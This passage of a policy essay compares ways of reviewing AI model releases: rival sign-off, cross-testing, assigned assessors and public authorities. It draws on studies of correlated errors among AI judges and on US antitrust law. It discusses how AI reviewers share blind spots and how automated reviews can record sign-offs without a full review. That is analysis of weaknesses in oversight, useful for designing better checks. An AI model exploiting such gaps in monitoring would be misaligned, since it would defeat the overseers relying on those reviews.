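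Competition from a third developer would weaken this motive, because some of the delayed company's customers would go to the third developer. This competition would also make leniency more stable. If g fell to zero, Alder would gain 200 by refusing a defective model and risk losing 810.

An outside assessor could change both outcomes by re-examining every refusal and letting sound models through. A developer that obstructed a rival would then gain only the few days that the re-examination took, and a modest penalty could cancel that gain. The effect on leniency is less obvious but may matter more. Birch can punish Alder only by refusing Alder's sound models, and the assessor would overturn those refusals. Without that threat, Alder can refuse the defective model and collect its 230. Birch might still retaliate outside the arrangement, for instance by cutting off Alder's staff from its products.

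Penalties for bad approvals would be a much more expensive way to get the same result. If the threat of retaliation remains, and the assessor re-checks one approval in ten and never misses a defect, the penalty would have to exceed 3,100, the value of 31 releases, before Alder would refuse to approve a model it knew was defective. Some re-checks are still necessary, because nothing else would expose a reviewer that approved a model without looking. The assessor could also plant faults in test versions of a model and count how many the reviewer reported.

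Published refusal rates would reveal obstruction sooner than leniency. If one model in 20 is defective, a reviewer that finds every defect still has a 60% chance of refusing none of the first ten models. The chance of no refusals falls below 5% only after about 60 reviews, which two developers might need years to complete. A careful reviewer would refuse three or more of the first ten only about 1% of the time. A reviewer that refused that many could still claim that its rival's models were defective that often. Publishing the reasons for each refusal, and the tests behind them, would let outsiders judge that claim.

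### The same mistakes in different models

Unlike Alder and Birch, who never overlook a defect in this example, real developers would miss some. They might miss the same ones, because they train their models in similar ways, run many of the same tests and use the same few outside assessors. They may also use AI models as reviewers, because a company produces far more code and test records than people can read.

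*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) bears on that last habit. It measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. In one set of results, covering 71 models, this happened about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if each model had picked among the three wrong answers at random. In another set, covering 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% expected by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors. Pairs of more accurate models also shared more errors, even after the researchers controlled for company and design.

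Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found the same tendency in newer models. They asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three competing companies, to pick the better answer in each of 400 pairs. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. With an error rate of 8%, the joint-miss formula implies that a second model would catch only about 40% of the first one's errors, compared with 92% if their errors were independent.

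Using a rival's model instead of one's own made little difference to the correlation, which was 0.42 for advanced models from different companies and 0.40 for three models from Google alone. On 300 pairs from a dataset about safe answers, the GPT, Claude and Grok models had a correlation of 0.60. They were right 71% of the time on average, but their majority vote was right only 68% of the time.

Both this study and Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, convert correlation into an effective number of judges. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation r:

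effective number = k/(1 + (k − 1)r)

Three judges with a correlation of r = 0.56 are worth about 1.4 independent ones. Adding judges with the same correlation moves the effective number toward 1/r but never past it. Kohli tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about how one sentence bears on another, such as whether it follows from or contradicts it. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges, and adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, when fewer than one would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel scored 72.0%, and its best member scored 71.8%.

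Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the right answer and deliberately included questions on which people disagreed. Some of the shared "errors" may therefore be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. None of these studies asked models to look for dangerous abilities or hidden aims in another model, so errors in a real safety review could be more or less correlated.

A reviewer with different blind spots is useful only if it is also good enough to see the fault. Hossain and colleagues made a panel of six advanced models more independent by adding five much smaller, freely downloadable ones, which shared few errors with the advanced models (a correlation of 0.07). This doubled the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. But the mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time, against 93.3% for the GPT, Claude and Grok models alone.

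### What a reviewer needs besides a different model

Zietsman (2026), an independent researcher, argues that using different models is not enough. Without a written specification, a model reviewing a program can check only whether the code is consistent with itself, not whether it does what was intended. A model from another company may have different gaps in its knowledge, but it has no more information about the program's purpose.

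Zietsman planted one bug in each of five short programs and had four AI systems review each program five times. Every bug broke a convention from a specialist field. In one program, the fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft were swapped. Only Gemini caught this, and it did so in all five reviews. Claude's output described the swapped figures as the official rule. None of the four systems ever caught the bug that broke a rule for coding medical diagnoses. Tests written in advance from the correct rules caught all five bugs.

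Five bugs are too few to establish a rate, and Zietsman wrote the tests knowing where the bugs were. Two of the four systems also ran on Anthropic models. The aircraft example supports using different models, because one of them caught the error. The medical example shows that errors can remain when no model knows the rule.

The problem may begin before any review. *SPECA* (2026), a study of security flaws in separately written versions of the software that runs the Ethereum network, suggests that teams relying on the same few AI models could introduce matching bugs. In that project, 76.5% of the valid findings came from checking whether a problem in one version also appeared in others. This fits the suggestion but doesn't test it, because the teams could have misread the same specification without AI. Knight and Leveson's programmers made matching mistakes without it in the 1980s.

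Automated reviews can also produce sign-offs that don't reflect a full review. In *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents*, Xu and Chen (2026) had one company's model review another's programming work. The reviews raised substantial points in eight of 20 cases, though Xu and Chen do not claim that the reviews improved the work. When they deliberately introduced faults into the reviewing system, it sometimes recorded a successful review with nothing in the result to show that the reviewer had received only part of the material.

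An external specification for releasing an AI model might list forbidden behaviours, the tests for each and the evidence a developer must supply. Outsiders should help write it, because two developers drafting it without outside help could leave out the same thing, as Rovai's two satellite programs did when they imported the same faulty list. Even then, the specification would cover only dangers that somebody had thought of, so reviewers would still need time to explore a model without a checklist.

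### What competition law allows

In the United States, the Sherman Act limits cooperation between rivals by prohibiting agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing and bare limits on output, as illegal whatever the motive. They judge others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

The law firm Holland & Knight warns that a court might treat an agreement to slow AI development as a limit on output, in which case a safety motive would probably not make it legal. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) describes a precedent in which an engineering society argued that price competition between engineers was unsafe. In 1978 the Supreme Court called this argument a "frontal assault on the basic policy" of the antitrust laws.

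Holland & Knight distinguishes between agreeing to slow down together and agreeing to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. By that reasoning, cross-testing looks fairly safe legally if the developer under test decides for itself what to do about the results. Mutual sign-off looks much riskier because it lets one competitor decide when another may sell. No court has ruled on either arrangement for AI, so this is inference.

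A legal analysis on Mondaq makes a similar distinction. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC reassured companies that they could share technical information about cyber threats. According to the analysis, sharing a model's vulnerabilities or reports of misuse resembles this, but discussing release dates or the pace of development does not.

Officials from both parties doubt that AI companies need an exemption. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under the previous administration, said that the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety. Stanley Woodward, the division's current head, offered to meet any developer with a concern. According to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de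 la IA*, he said on 17 September 2026 that none had asked and that the administration was considering extending the 2014 guidance to AI. However, none of these officials said that developers may agree on how fast to work.

Developers have taken different positions. Amodei asked for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, said his company could work with Anthropic and Google on safety without a waiver, and compared this to cooperation among airlines. The two may have had different activities in mind. Amodei's plan includes possible limits on the computing power companies use for training, which is much closer to a limit on output than sharing test results is. Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026) reports that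 by 7 October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

Evan Miller of the law firm Vinson & Elkins argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing procedures leave more room for joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests. A company can, for example, ask the Justice Department for a letter saying whether it would challenge a particular plan. Most of the experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption but would welcome guidance. One pointed to a long history of industries using safety as a pretext for standards that kept competitors out.

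Clearer antitrust rules could help because uncertainty may prevent even useful cooperation. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter joint testing, and surveys possible legal protections. The US antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and were still working on new ones in July 2026. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a bill that would let AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to take their data. As Claims Journal describes it, the bill would protect warnings between developers but not a veto by one developer over another.

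Guidance from the agencies would not stop private lawsuits. On 18 September four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company, now called SpaceXAI, alleging that they had illegally agreed to slow down. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, but object to competitors deciding "among themselves that competition is too dangerous", as quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. The main evidence in press accounts is that the other companies' leaders publicly endorsed Amodei's essay, which seems weak support for an actual agreement. A signed contract for mutual sign-off would give plaintiffs much stronger evidence.

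### A standards body or a closed club

Supporters of an industry standards body want to keep the decision away from rivals and politicians. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) argues for independent standard-setting and auditing instead of a regulator under White House control. One of the Chamber's experts thought a standard-setting organisation could deal with safety concerns under existing competition law.

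Critics fear that the largest companies would write rules that suit themselves. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that established companies can afford expensive safety requirements and new ones can't. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that some lawmakers and smaller technology companies share the worry. AI Central adds that the White House accord asks only for controls that its signatories already have, so a law based on it would mainly burden their competitors. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, China Daily likened Amodei's plan to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list.

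Neither side can prove its case by appealing to motives. A company can sincerely believe that a rule is necessary and also profit from it, and critics who would have to comply have interests of their own. A better test is whether the rule requires anything burdensome of those who wrote it. Another is whether a small developer can get a model tested at an affordable price by someone other than a competitor.

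### Who tests and who decides

The table compares four designs. Its judgements are inferences from the two-developer example, the law and the experience of other industries.

| Design | Risk of easy approval | Risk of unjustified refusal | Who decides on release | American antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-testing without a veto | Moderate, because a harsh report may invite one in return | Low, though a rival may exaggerate faults | The developer | Fairly low |
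| Mutual sign-off | High if the companies meet repeatedly | High if a rival's delay is valuable | The rival | High |
| Assigned third parties | Low if the developer neither chooses nor pays them | Low | The developer, unless the assessor has a veto | Low, unless rivals jointly agree on the pace |
| Public authority | Depends on expertise and political pressure | Moderate, because officials may fear blame for an accident more than for a delay | The authority or a court | Very low |

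Mutual sign-off is the only one of the four that gives a competitor the final word, and that is its main weakness. Cross-testing still draws on rivals, who know where such models tend to fail and have little wish to flatter one another, but a developer can ignore the results. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, says that outside testers cannot change a company's behaviour by themselves. She wants an obligation to fix deficiencies and a way to report failed checks to the outsiders they affect.

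Third-party assessors have no product to protect, but somebody has to pay them and give them work. The reforms in Gujarat solved this with random assignment, a central fund and re-checks. AI has far fewer qualified assessors than Gujarat had audit firms, so random assignment might mean choosing among three or four assessors, all known to the developer. A central fund would be easier to set up, and developers could pay into it in proportion to the computing power they use.

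A public authority could compel a developer to stop without any agreement between competitors, though the usefulness of that power would depend on the details. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* reports that Anthropic has drafted a bill under which evaluators overseen by the Commerce Department would determine whether a model posed an imminent risk. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control, and involve at least $1 billion in damage or at least 50 people killed or seriously injured. Only a federal court in Washington could halt the model, and only at the Commerce Department's request. Developers might end up paying the evaluators.

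This would protect developers from arbitrary refusals, which are a risk when a rival holds a veto. But the threshold is so high that an authority could do nothing about most of the faults an evaluator is likely to find. In *Of course the government should regulate AI* (Los Angeles Times, 2026), Michael Hiltzik complains more broadly that AI companies welcome regulation as long as they have designed it.

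The designs can also be combined. Rivals could test a model and send their findings to an assigned assessor, which would check them and publish the reasons for its conclusion, while a public authority kept the power to delay the release. A developer would then gain little by exaggerating a fault in a rival's model, since the assessor would examine the claim. It would also have less to fear from reporting a real fault, since the rival could not block its next model in return. The arrangement would be slow, and it would still depend on an assessor able to recognise a fault that every developer had missed.
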